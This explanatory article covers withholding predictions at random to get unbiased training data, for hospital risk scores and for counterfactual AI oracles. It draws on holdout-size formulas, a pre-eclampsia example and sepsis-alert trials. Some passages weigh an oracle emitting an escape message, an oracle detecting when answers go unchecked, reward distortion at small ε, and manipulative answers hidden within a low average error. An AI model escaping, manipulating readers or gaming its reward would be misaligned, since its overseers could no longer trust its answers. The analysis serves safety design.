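A designer can get enough data on rare cases by giving each group its own probability of having a score withheld. To collect 250 outcomes with unread scores from every group each year, a hospital would withhold half the scores in a group of 500 patients and 0.5% of those in a group of 50,000. When the small group is also the sickest, hospitals may be inclined, for ethical reasons, to withhold its scores less often than the large group's.

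Analysts can correct for unequal probabilities with inverse probability weighting, which counts each unread case as 1/e(x) cases. Suppose a hospital withholds scores as follows:

| Group | Patients | Risk without the score | Chance of withholding | Unread outcomes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 9,000 | 10% | 20% | 1,800 | 5 |
| Gravely ill | 1,000 | 60% | 2% | 20 | 50 |

If the unread cases match the true risks, 180 of the less ill patients and 12 of the gravely ill have the outcome. The plain average is 192/1,820, or 10.5%, although the average risk for all 10,000 patients is 15%. Weighting recovers the right figure:

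(180 × 5 + 12 × 50) / (1,800 × 5 + 20 × 50) = 1,500/10,000 = 15%

But this estimate depends heavily on 20 people, who make up about 1% of the unread cases and account for about three-quarters of the estimate's variance. Two more bad outcomes among them would raise the estimate by one percentage point.

If the hospital lowered the sicker patients' chance of withholding to 0.2%, it would expect only two unread cases among them, each with a weight of 500. There would be a 13.5% chance of having none, and the formula would then give 10%, the risk of the less sick patients, with no sign of a problem. Analysts who estimated the probabilities from the sample would at least notice the problem, because they would have to divide by zero.

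Analysts often cap large weights to stabilize an estimate. In this example, a cap of 20 would give a more stable estimate of 12.1%, which is too low. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated long-term studies in which patients in poor health were almost always treated. Even slight shortages of untreated patients made weighted estimates erratic and biased, especially when the weights were capped aggressively.

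In such studies, doctors make a new treatment decision at each visit, and analysts multiply the weights from successive visits. Analysts would also have to multiply weights if a hospital drew again every week to decide whether to withhold a patient's score. With a 10% chance of withholding each time, a patient whose score stayed hidden for four weeks would have a weight of 10,000. Drawing once per patient would keep the weight at 10.

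Weights are unnecessary if a model estimates each group's risk separately, because everyone in a group had the same chance of having their score withheld. They matter when analysts want an average across groups, or when a model is too simple to fit every group well.

### Randomizing the action instead of the display

Some organizations let people or software use a prediction but randomize what happens afterward. The payments company Stripe has a model that blocks transactions it judges fraudulent, and Stripe never finds out whether the model was right about a blocked payment. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes adding randomness to the live system, both to evaluate the current model and to get unbiased training data for the next one.

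In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of randomization helps a hospital notice that a model has become less accurate. They simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. In one version, clinicians see the prediction and then decide whether each patient gets a follow-up appointment after five days. In the other, the choice is random, with known probabilities that still favor the option the model recommends. Analysts can use those probabilities as weights without estimating them.

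One new patient arrived at each time point, and the researchers changed the patients' risks at time 500. They compared three criteria for raising an alarm. The most lenient requires the model's positive and negative predictions to remain accurate on average, and a stricter one requires this within each of several chosen groups. The strictest requires predicted risks to be no more extreme than true risks for any kind of patient.

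Randomization sped up detection in only some of the 12 settings. It helped when the change affected outcomes with a follow-up appointment, but slowed detection when the change affected outcomes without one. Clinicians booked fewer appointments when they decided for themselves, so randomizing produced more data on patients with appointments and less on those without.

Randomization also helped the two more lenient criteria more than the strictest one, because they use inverse weights, which randomization made less extreme. The strictest criterion uses no such weights and consistently detected the change best. Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital in this situation could reasonably use the strictest criterion without randomizing. But that assumes clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their choices, which is false if they can see frailty that the records omit.

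These results apply only indirectly to withholding because Feng and colleagues randomize treatment, and clinicians see the score in both versions. The data show a patient's risk with and without an appointment, but the risk when the score is withheld also depends on which patients clinicians would book without it.

The paper also makes the point that positivity is more likely to fail as a model becomes more accurate. The formula in the simulation shows how this can happen:

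P(appointment) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

Here e is the mathematical constant, d is the predicted reduction in risk from an appointment, and k measures how closely decisions follow the model. Clinicians have a k of 6 and the random draw has a k of 2. If the model predicts a reduction of 50 percentage points, clinicians book appointments for 95% of such patients, and each patient without one needs a weight of about 21. The random draw assigns appointments to 73%, so each patient without one needs a weight of only 3.7.

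Clinicians who trust an accurate model rarely go against it, so the hospital learns little about the option the model advises against. Withholding predictions at random avoids this problem, because the chance of withholding one doesn't depend on how much people trust the model.

### Why a tiny ε is fragile

An ideal reward-maximizer has the same best answer for any ε above zero, but only if episodes in which the answer is read bring exactly zero reward, because ε then multiplies the whole expected reward.

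Suppose a software bug lets users' ratings count toward the reward, and users slightly prefer higher forecasts. A read answer o then earns a stray reward of k × o, where k is a small constant. If the accurate answer is μ, the expected reward under squared error, apart from a constant, is

−ε(o − μ)² + (1 − ε)ko

This is highest at

o = μ + k(1 − ε)/(2ε)

Take an accurate answer of 50% and a k of 0.01, so that a forecast of 100% earns only 0.01 more from users than a forecast of 0%:

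| ε | Answer with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 54.5% |
| 0.05 | 59.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% |

The gain from accuracy shrinks as ε does, but the stray reward doesn't, so a bug that hardly matters when ε is 0.5 ruins the forecast when ε is 0.01. The operators could keep the average gain from accuracy constant by multiplying the reward for unread episodes by 1/ε. The oracle would then have to learn from rare, very large rewards, which have the same drawback as extreme weights.

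A tiny ε also slows learning. A commenter in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* warns that if ε is as small as the chance that an untrained oracle will produce an escape message at random, people might read such a message before the oracle has learned much. For every 1,000 training episodes, people read about 9,000 answers if ε is 10%, and about a billion if ε is one in a million. Another participant suggests training the oracle on other data first and using erasure events to keep it up to date. That would reduce how many answers people read from a half-trained oracle, but would not protect against stray rewards.

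### Varying the prediction instead of withholding it

Operators who don't want to withhold anything could publish every prediction but vary its value at random. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyze what developers can learn this way. They want to know the expected outcome for a person with features x if the published prediction is ŷ:

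M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The "do" means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have said.

An ordinary model always gives the same prediction for the same features, so its records generally can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. This is a failure of positivity. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) explains that when a prediction can take any value, positivity requires every value of interest to be possible for every kind of case.

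Adding random noise to the model's prediction makes other values possible. If the noise has no limits, developers with enough data can learn the effect of any prediction, but if it never exceeds 5 percentage points, they can learn only about predictions within 5 points of the model's own.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on US census data with simulated effects of predictions. Without noise, an analysis that included the predictions attributed the entire outcome to them and did worse on a new model than an analysis that ignored them. With noise, the first analysis recovered the true relationship. A little noise was enough with 200,000 training cases, but with 5,000 the errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones.

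In the example of the 26 fictional companies, this method cannot identify a company's baseline, which is the profit it makes when nobody sees a prediction. If the baseline is 20, publishing a prediction of o leads to a profit of 14 + 0.6o. Operators can learn this whole relationship by varying o, but they can't work out the baseline from it. Publishing a prediction of 10 would also lead to a profit of 20, but nothing in the data distinguishes that prediction from the others.

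Publishing a prediction of zero can't replace publishing nothing, because it would lower the profit to 14. Similarly, a doctor who would examine a patient as usual without a score may send the patient home after seeing a score of 0%.

Varied predictions are therefore more useful for deciding what to publish than for estimating what the risk would be without the score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review methods that try out different published models to find the one with the smallest error after people respond to its predictions. These methods can suit a company that wants its forecasts to come true. Applied to an oracle, they would reward it for steering outcomes as well as for learning, and erasure events are meant to prevent that steering.

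Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender that varied its predictions would be assigning interest rates at random, which regulations rule out. Their analysis also assumes that the prediction about one person does not affect anyone else's outcome, which is doubtful for competing companies.

If a model gives only yes-or-no predictions, developers may not need to randomize. They can compare people just above and just below the model's threshold, who are nearly alike but receive different predictions. Without further assumptions, the result holds only near the threshold. The comparison also does not measure people's risk when no prediction is shown, because everyone in it has a visible prediction.

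## How many answers to withhold

The chance of erasure, ε, must be above zero for every kind of question, but the operators still have to decide how high to set it. Each withheld answer gives the oracle one outcome that no prediction has influenced, but somebody goes without the answer. If ε is small, almost everyone gets an answer, but the oracle learns slowly and nearly all its answers influence the world in the meantime. A large ε lets the oracle learn quickly with little influence on the world, but few people get answers.

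Hospitals face the same choice when they decide how many patients should go without a risk score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues found no earlier work on the best size for this group, called the holdout set, so they derived the size themselves. They first asked whether a hospital should withhold any scores at all.

### Four ways to keep a score up to date

Suppose f, the risk without the score, drifts as patients and medicine change. The hospital decides at regular intervals whether to replace its score.

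| Strategy | What the score learns from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Patients from before the score came into use | The score goes out of date |
| Naive updating | Recent patients whose clinicians saw the score | The score learns g, the risk with the score in use |
| Holdout set | Recent patients, chosen at random, who had no score | Those patients lose the score's benefit |
| Idealized benchmark | Recent outcomes under f, with no need to withhold anything | Impossible in practice |

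Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the benchmark the "oracle" strategy. In statistics, an oracle is an ideal competitor with information nobody really has. The term does not refer here to a question-answering AI.

A strategy's excess is the number of extra adverse outcomes it leads to compared with a score that always equals f. If N patients arrive per year, the excess from no update or from naive updating grows at least in proportion to N. The proof for naive updating uses two consecutive periods. If the score in the first period is far from f, extra adverse outcomes occur in that period. If it is close to f, clinicians use it to prevent many outcomes, so the recorded risks are well below f, and the score retrained on them leads to extra adverse outcomes in the second period. Either way there is some harm per patient, so the total grows with the number of patients.

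A holdout set does better, but how much better depends on when the hospital updates the score. If it updates at a fixed interval, the loss still grows in proportion to N, because each score becomes slightly outdated before the next one replaces it. The benchmark's scores also become outdated, and as N grows, the ratio of the holdout strategy's loss to the benchmark's approaches one, while the ratio for the other strategies stays above one.

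If the hospital also updates more often as N grows, the cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). Suppose the number of patients rises a thousandfold. The hospital makes each holdout set 10 times larger and updates 10 times as often. That multiplies each source of cost by 100:

- There are 10 times as many updates, each with 10 times as many patients going without a score.
- There are 1,000 times as many patients, but the score's squared error from limited training data is a tenth as large.
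- There are 1,000 times as many patients, but each score has a tenth as long to go stale.

The cost per patient falls to a tenth of what it was.

These theorems describe growth, so they don't guarantee that a holdout set is worthwhile in a small hospital. They also assume that drift is gradual and large enough to matter, that squared error falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of training cases n rises, and that the harm from an inaccurate score is proportional to its squared error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the last assumption can be loosened considerably. If the model is too simple to ever match f, the holdout strategy's total harm grows in proportion to N as well, though they expect it to stay closer to the benchmark than the alternatives do. Without drift, the hospital should leave a good score alone, and naive updating still does harm.

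Another simulation covered 200,000 patients at each of 50 time points, with an update after every tenth. The cost rose slowly with no updates and sharply with naive updating. With a holdout set, it stayed low except for a spike before each update, when half or all of the patients at that time point went without a score.

### Why the existing records are not enough

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, without further information, a hospital that has never withheld a score cannot infer f from the scores it issued and what happened next.

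An accurate score and one that is far too high can produce identical records. Suppose 20% of the patients who scored 30% had the outcome. Their risk without the score may have been 30%, in which case the score was exactly right and clinicians who used it prevented the outcome in 10 of every hundred patients. Their risk without the score may instead have been 10%, in which case the score was far too high and led to unnecessary treatment that caused the outcome in 10 of every hundred.

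Knowing how useful scores are in general isn't enough to determine f. Suppose the hospital knows that a perfect score lowers risk by 10 percentage points, and that an imperfect one adds back five times its squared error. In the first case the error is zero, so the observed risk is 30% − 10% = 20%. In the second case the error is 0.2, which adds back 5 × 0.2² = 20%, so the observed risk is 10% − 10% + 20% = 20%. Both values of f fit everything the hospital knows. With many kinds of patients the ambiguity is worse, because this relationship constrains only the average across them.

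Records of who received treatment would add information, but they leave out much of what clinicians see and do. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that when a score guides complex decisions and the risks drift unpredictably, essentially no method without a holdout set can keep tracking f.

### The cost formula

To find the best size for the holdout set, they add up the cost for everyone:

ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

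N is now the number of patients between one update and the next, and n of them get no score. The average cost per patient without a score is k₁. The other N − n patients get a score trained on n outcomes, and their average cost, k₂(n), falls as n rises. The cost can be cases of disease, deaths or money, provided k₁ and k₂(n) use the same unit. Each score is trained on the patients who went without one in the previous period, so the formula treats the two periods as equal in size.

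If we treat k₁ as a constant, we assume that unscored patients get the same care however many there are, which is false if clinicians learn to imitate the score. Suppose k₁ is constant, more data always improves the score but by diminishing amounts, and a score trained on enough data is better than none but one trained on very little is worse. Then, as the fraction of scores withheld grows, the total cost falls to a single minimum and then rises.

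A simple learning curve gives an explicit answer. Let k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost per patient with a perfectly trained score and a measures how much a shortage of data hurts. Apart from terms that don't depend on n, the total is

(k₁ − c)·n + aN/n

The first term is what patients lose by going without a score, and the second is what everyone else loses because the score is imperfect. The sum is smallest at

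n* = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

where the two terms are equal. For example, let a = 2 and k₁ − c = 0.2, so that a perfect score would prevent 20 adverse outcomes per hundred patients.

| Cases, N | Best number to withhold | Share of cases | Extra adverse outcomes per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 38 |
| 10,000 | 316 | 3.2% | 12 |
| 1 million | 3,162 | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| 100 million | 31,623 | 0.03% | 0.1 |

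The best number of answers to withhold rises only with the square root of the population size, N, so the best share falls as N grows. Withholding more is justified in a larger population because more people benefit from each improvement in the score. The number rises more slowly than N because each further outcome improves the score by less.

The square-root rule is easier to use when written in terms of the break-even size, M, which is the number of training outcomes at which a score is exactly as good as no score. M is the n that satisfies a/n = k₁ − c, which here is 10. The rule then becomes n* = √(M·N), and the best share to withhold is √(M/N). A designer who can guess M and the number of cases each version of the model will handle, N, can roughly estimate how many answers to withhold.

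### The pre-eclampsia example

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the full method to ASPRE, the preeclampsia score that guides aspirin prescriptions. They imagined a region of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year and the score updated every five years, so N is about 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem to be at highest risk, which cuts their risk of preeclampsia by about 63%. Without the score, doctors choose the 10% using existing guidelines, and this group includes only about a fifth of the women who would develop preeclampsia.

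The team did not have ASPRE's original data, so they simulated women to match published statistics. They then trained scores on samples of different sizes to see how k₂(n) falls. One method assumes the curve is a power law, an⁻ᵇ + c. The other starts from that shape but lets the curve depart from it to fit the data.

| Version and method | Best holdout set | Range | Expected cases over five years |
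|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft, power law | 10,271 | 8,103 to 12,438 | 8,172 |
| Published version, power law | 12,684 | 10,811 to 14,556 | 8,177 |
| Both versions, flexible curve | 13,313 | 9,210 to 17,619 | 8,164 |

The ranges for the power law are 90% confidence intervals. The range for the flexible curve covers sizes with more than a 10% chance of beating the estimated minimum.

The estimates are reported inconsistently. The abstract of the 2025 journal article by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommends a holdout set of around 10,000, but its text recommends around 12,000. Their 2023 draft gives 10,271, which also appears in *ASPRE example* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for the team's software. The discrepancy makes almost no practical difference. On the tutorial's fitted curve, withholding 12,684 scores instead of 10,271 leads to one or two more cases in five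 years.

In the published version, the risk of preeclampsia is 2.354% for a woman without a score and 2.034% for a woman with one. This difference amounts to about 41 extra cases among the 12,684 women without scores. If nobody had a score, there would be about 1,240 more cases than under the recommended plan. These figures depend on simulated women and a simple rule for aspirin, so they illustrate the method better than they predict results in a real health service.

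### Why it is safer to withhold too many

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the high side. The tutorial's curve, k₂(n) = 0.347n^(−0.889) + 0.02025, shows why:

| Holdout set | Expected cases | Cases above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,404 | 232 |
| 2,500 | 8,242 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 8,189 | 17 |
| 10,271 | 8,172 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 8,187 | 15 |
| 40,000 | 8,243 | 71 |

Withholding about 9,000 too few scores loses 232 cases, while withholding almost 10,000 too many loses 15. Each unnecessarily withheld score adds at most a small fixed loss, but too little training data makes risk scores worse for hundreds of thousands of women.

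The advice to err on the high side is weaker for a designer whose estimate could be wrong by a factor instead of by a fixed amount. A withheld group half the best size loses 17 cases and one double the best size loses 15, which is nearly the same. Erring high is still safer in the worst case, because withholding too many scores leaves everybody without one, as they were before the score existed, and a score trained on far too few patients can be worse than no score.

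The curve is the hardest part to estimate. Developers can measure how prediction error falls as n grows by training on subsets of their unread outcomes, but they also need to know how much harm a given error does. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that harm should be roughly proportional to squared error, because if clinicians do best with an accurate score, small errors in either direction hardly matter. To find the constant of proportionality, a hospital could ask experts or give some patients a deliberately weaker score, though the team considers the latter ethically tenuous and expensive.

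Some learning curves also have a bump, where more data temporarily makes a model worse. In a simulation with such a curve, the power-law method chose a size between two dips in the cost, far from the best one, while the flexible method found both dips. The team recommends running both methods and trusting the flexible one if they disagree. The R package *OptHoldoutSize* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues) implements both.

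A better model can need more withheld scores than a worse one. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, a random forest performed better than a logistic regression at every size of holdout set, yet its best size was larger. The best size depends on how fast a model is still improving as the set grows, and a flexible model may keep improving after a simple one has stopped.

### From patients to an oracle's questions

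The same formula applies to an oracle once its terms have new meanings:

| Term | For an oracle |
|---|---|
| N | Questions that one version of the oracle answers before the next replaces it |
| n | Erased answers, which number εN on average |
| k₁ | Average loss per question when people decide without the answer |
| k₂(n) | Average loss per question when people read an answer from an oracle trained on n unread outcomes |

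With the simple learning curve, the best erasure probability is ε* = √(M/N).

Hospitals can measure k₁ by counting cases among unscored patients. An oracle's operators would struggle to measure it, because one question might concern a share price and the next an epidemic, and the losses have no common unit. They could estimate k₁ separately for each kind of decision, but they would still have to weigh one kind against another.

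The break-even size M is also unclear when questions differ, because an oracle learns little about earthquakes from an unread outcome about wheat prices. Suppose its questions fall into 100 equally common kinds, and it learns nothing about one kind from another. Each kind then needs its own √(M·N/100) erasures, so the total is 10 times what it would be if all the questions were of one kind. With a million questions and an M of 10, that means about 31,600 erased answers instead of 3,160.

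Earlier training has the opposite effect. A modern model would already know a great deal, as if it had learned from m unread outcomes before the first question. If k₂(n) = c + a/(n + m), the best number of erasures becomes √(M·(N + m)) − m. With N = 10,000 questions and M = 10, it falls from 316 to 218 when m is 100, and to zero when m is 1,000. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that old knowledge helps only up to a point, since even perfect knowledge of last year's risks doesn't reveal how they have changed since.

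More erasures can't reduce c either. Even a perfectly trained oracle's predictions for the 26 fictional companies are wrong once published, because publishing them raises profits by 30%. If readers want to know what will happen after they read the answer, c may be so high that no number of erasures makes the oracle worth consulting.

Operators need unread outcomes for testing as well as for training. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes an unbiased way to evaluate a model using data both from people who received an intervention and from people who did not. A method like this might let operators withhold fewer answers for tests. They would have to avoid using the test results to reward the oracle or to decide which version to keep.

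### Outcomes that take time

The formula assumes that outcomes are available by the time the next version is due. In the pre-eclampsia example, doctors compute the score in early pregnancy, so the birth may be about six months later. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend withholding scores late in the five-year period so that the training data is recent. But if the hospital waits too long, many of the women will not yet have given birth when it wants to retrain.

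For an oracle, a delay also means people read more answers from a poorly trained system. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions a month and the operators want outcomes for 500 questions whose answers nobody read before they retrain.

| ε | Outcome known the next day | Outcome known after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months, 4,500 answers read | 8 months, 7,200 answers read |
| 50% | 1 month, 500 answers read | 4 months, 2,000 answers read |
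| 100% | 2 weeks, none read | 3½ months, none read |

A larger ε shortens the time it takes to collect the cases but not the wait for their outcomes. If the questions are about events ten years away, the oracle gets no useful feedback in its first ten years, whatever ε is. Training it on questions that resolve quickly would help only if the skill carries over to long-range questions, and nobody could check that before the long-range outcomes arrived.

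Delay also makes the data older. When an oracle learns from three-month forecasts, the newest forecasts it can learn from are always at least three months old, so fast drift does more damage when outcomes take longer to arrive.

### Starting silent, then lowering ε

The operators don't have to use the same ε throughout. They could start with a silent period, in which ε is 1 and nobody sees any answers, and then lower ε.

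*Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* (Hinson, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent period at five emergency departments. The software estimated which patients with known or suspected Covid-19 would soon need critical care. Clinicians could not see its output during the first 4,322 visits, but could during the next 11,348. The area under the curve for critical care was 0.91 in the earlier records that the team used for development and 0.85 in the silent period. This drop appeared before anyone relied on the software, and clinicians' reactions cannot explain it because they had not seen the predictions in either case.

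Withholding answers at the start is efficient because an early outcome improves every later answer. The earlier example with 10,000 cases illustrates this if we assume that the score starts with the break-even number of 10 outcomes, that developers retrain it after each new unread outcome, and that nothing drifts.

| Schedule | Scores withheld | Extra adverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the first 306, then none | 306 | 123 |
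| Withhold 3.06% throughout | 306 | 280 |
| Withhold 5.5% throughout (the best constant rate) | 550 | 248 |

The silent period more than halves the harm for the same number of withheld scores. With an oracle, it also keeps people from reading answers while the system is close to guessing. And because nobody reads any answers during this period, related answers can't affect the outcomes.

But a silent period that ends in full disclosure has two serious weaknesses. Its data go out of date, sometimes quickly. Among the visits that Hinson and colleagues studied, the share prompted by concerns about Covid-19 fell from 18.6% in the silent period to 7.9% afterwards. The other weakness applies only to a capable oracle, which might work out from the date or the wording of a question that the silent period is over. Once ε is zero, no answer can earn a reward, so accurate answers during the silent period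 don't guarantee accurate answers later. The operators should therefore lower ε to a small positive value and keep it there.

### When drift calls for a higher ε

Under the square-root rule, the long-run value of ε should rise when drift is faster, because more frequent updates leave each version with fewer questions to handle. Suppose people ask a million questions a year and M is 10. With one update a year, the operators should erase 3,162 answers, or 0.3%. If drift forces them to update every quarter, each version handles 250,000 questions and needs 1,581 erasures. That makes 6,325 erasures a year, or 0.6%, so updating four times as often doubles ε.

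The hospital or the oracle's operators shouldn't update the model more often than drift requires. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) warns that a model adapted too early or too often can fit random noise. If that happened, the hospital or operators would be withholding more answers and getting less reliable predictions.

A hospital can also withhold scores only in the period just before each update, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend for ASPRE. Their 12,684 women are 3.2% of all pregnancies over five years. To choose them all from the final year, the hospital would have to withhold 16% of that year's scores, or 32% if it used only the final six months. The data would be more recent than with a constant rate, but the hospital would have no unread outcomes for at least the first four years and could miss a change in that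 time. An oracle on this schedule would also have an ε of zero for years.

A low constant rate with occasional increases avoids this problem. The constant rate lets operators detect when the oracle's predictions have become inaccurate. If they erase 100 answers a month about events that the oracle considers 20% likely, and the true frequency rises to 30%, a standard statistical test will detect the change in about 70% of months. They can then raise ε until they have enough new outcomes to retrain the oracle. After an abrupt change, such as a pandemic or a financial crash, old outcomes may be almost useless, and briefly withholding every answer may be the quickest remedy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly suggest using a holdout set to reset a score after an unexpected disaster.

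The alarm has to rely on outcomes from cases where nobody read the forecast. If forecasts and outcomes diverge only when people read the forecasts, the readers' response may be the cause, and retraining on more cases with unread forecasts would not correct the divergence.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts influence as a benefit. In it, reading an answer helps whenever k₂(n) is below k₁, and only inaccuracy does harm. But an accurate forecast can also do harm, for instance by starting a bank run or leading everyone to make the same bet.

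If each read answer does an average harm of h to other people, operators can add h to k₂(n), and the best number of erasures becomes

n* = √(aN / (k₁ − c − h))

With 10,000 questions, a = 2 and k₁ − c = 0.2, an h of 0.15 doubles the best number of answers to withhold from 316 to 632. If h reaches 0.2, it is best to withhold every answer. But h is harder to measure than the other quantities, because the harm may fall on people who never asked a question and may build up over many answers.

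The formula fits a manipulative system less well. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to squared error, so a slightly wrong score does slight harm. A manipulative oracle could have a tiny average error across a million answers and do all its damage with one of them. The learning curve would not show this, because it describes how an honest model improves with data.

The formula's recommended values of ε also offer little protection against such a system. At an ε of 0.3%, people would almost certainly read a single manipulative answer. If the system kept producing them, it would take about 220 for the operators to have an even chance of withholding at least one. At 3.2% it would take 22, and at 10% about seven. Even then, a bad score would be the only consequence unless somebody examined the withheld answer.

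The formula also gives the smallest ε for the most widely used systems. At 100 million questions, operators following it would withhold 0.03% of answers, even though a system that popular has the most influence and a stray reward for pleasing readers distorts answers more when ε is small. For a system with enough earlier training, the formula gives an ε of zero, which removes the counterfactual oracle's only incentive to be accurate. Operators therefore need to set a minimum ε for safety and use the formula only to decide whether to go above it.

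## What withholding costs, and when it is acceptable

Any erasure probability above zero leaves some people without an answer they would have used. A hospital that wants to withhold patients' risk scores at random usually needs approval from an ethics review board. The board's decision depends first on whether anyone knows that the score helps.

### While nobody knows whether the score helps

Doctors justify randomized trials by clinical equipoise, or uncertainty within the profession about which option is better for patients. While equipoise lasts, withholding a score deprives patients of no proven benefit and may spare them some harm. In the PRERISK trial, women whose preeclampsia scores were withheld had no more complications than the others, and fewer of their babies needed help with breathing.

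A Welsh trial had a similar result. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) tested PRISM, which estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission within a year, as SPARRA does in Scotland. Thirty-two general practices received the software in random order, and the researchers followed 230,099 patients. Once a practice had the score, emergency admissions rose by about 1% and time in hospital by about 3%. Care cost £76 more per patient per year. Patients who returned a questionnaire reported slightly better physical health and slightly lower satisfaction, but the researchers found no convincing evidence of benefit. Practices had to start reviewing their highest-risk patients when the software arrived, so the increases may be due to the reviews rather than the score.

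In other cases, the patients without the prediction do seem to lose something. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if they get antibiotics early. The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the medical records software Epic sells to hospitals, alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. In 2019, MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, did not know whether the alerts would help in its emergency department or merely wear out the staff. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes how the hospital displayed the alert for about half of its patients and only logged it for the rest.

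| Result | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Died within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not (p = 0.077). When the alert appeared, the software also notified a pharmacist, so the trial measured the combined effect of the alert and the pharmacist's response.

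### When the uncertainty ends

A board can require a stopping rule, which states in advance what evidence would end the concealment. An independent safety board reviewed PRERISK after a quarter of the planned number of women had enrolled, and again after half. At MetroHealth, the alerts seemed to work. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the director, Emily Barey, says that the trial ended early and that the hospital then turned on the alerts for every emergency patient. Barey's employer sells the model, but Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* also reports that MetroHealth kept using it.

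Stopping early is good for the next patients, but it ends the collection of outcomes that the alert has not influenced. MetroHealth's analysis included 313 such patients, whose estimated risk of death was 9.9%, give or take 3.3 percentage points. This is too few patients to retrain a model with dozens of inputs. Trials that stop early because of a good result also tend to overestimate the benefit, since a run of luck makes stopping more likely.

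A positive result at one hospital may not end the uncertainty at others. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* reports that in 2023 the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. MetroHealth had measured a sensitivity of 89.5%, but it used a lower alert threshold and counted only deaths and long intensive care stays among patients with suspected infection.

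Results for other sepsis alerts are also mixed:

- HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) covers a trial with 60,055 ward patients in which fewer patients died when staff could see the alerts. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a staggered introduction across 45 wards, all of which began with hidden alerts.
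- A randomized staggered introduction of septic shock alerts, summarized in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, made no material difference. Patients received the recommended early treatment in 39.0% of cases in one condition and 38.9% in the other.
- A review for AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, found that the recent evidence did not support sepsis prediction tools as a way to reduce adult deaths.

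A board therefore has to ask whether this score helps at this hospital, and it may have to ask again when the score is updated. A trial of version 1 is weak evidence about version 5, which developers may have trained on different patients after years of drift. If nobody has tested the new version, there may again be equipoise about whether it helps, and the hospital could justify another concealed arm as an ordinary trial.

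A holdout set has no planned end, so its stopping rule has to be based on harm to the patients who go without a score, and small harms are hard to detect. Suppose going without the score raises a patient's risk from 10% to 11%. A hospital that shows the score to almost everyone else would need outcomes from about 7,700 patients without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Many hospitals would never reach that number, so the board has to judge the likely harm beforehand instead of relying on monitoring.

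### Withholding a score that works

Once the evidence shows that a score helps, equipoise can no longer justify withholding it. Chislett and colleagues argue that an established score either improves care, in which case there is no equipoise, or doesn't, in which case the hospital has no reason to use it. (For many scores in use, nobody knows which is true, because they haven't been properly tested.) Withholding a score known to help must therefore be justified by keeping the score accurate for later patients.

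Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing who goes without a risk score. The hospital can pick patients at random, pick whole clinics at random, or ask for volunteers.

| Principle | Random patients | Random clinics | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Some patients lose the score's help, but later patients get an accurate score | The same, if the clinics are typical | Patients give up the help knowingly, but later patients get a less accurate score |
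| Avoiding harm | Acceptable only if going without the score is low-risk | The same | The same, because consent doesn't excuse serious harm |
| Autonomy | Patients have no say | Patients have no say, but everyone at a clinic is treated alike | Patients choose and can change their minds |
| Justice | No group is singled out | Care depends on where people live | Groups that volunteer more often bear more of the loss |
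| Truthfulness | Patients may wrongly assume that their doctor has a score | The same | Patients know, and can ask for the score |

The truthfulness problem is probably the easiest of these to reduce. A hospital could tell all its patients that it withholds some scores at random, and why, without saying whose. Patients would then know that their own scores might be withheld, although they still would not have chosen this.

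### Why volunteers make poor training data

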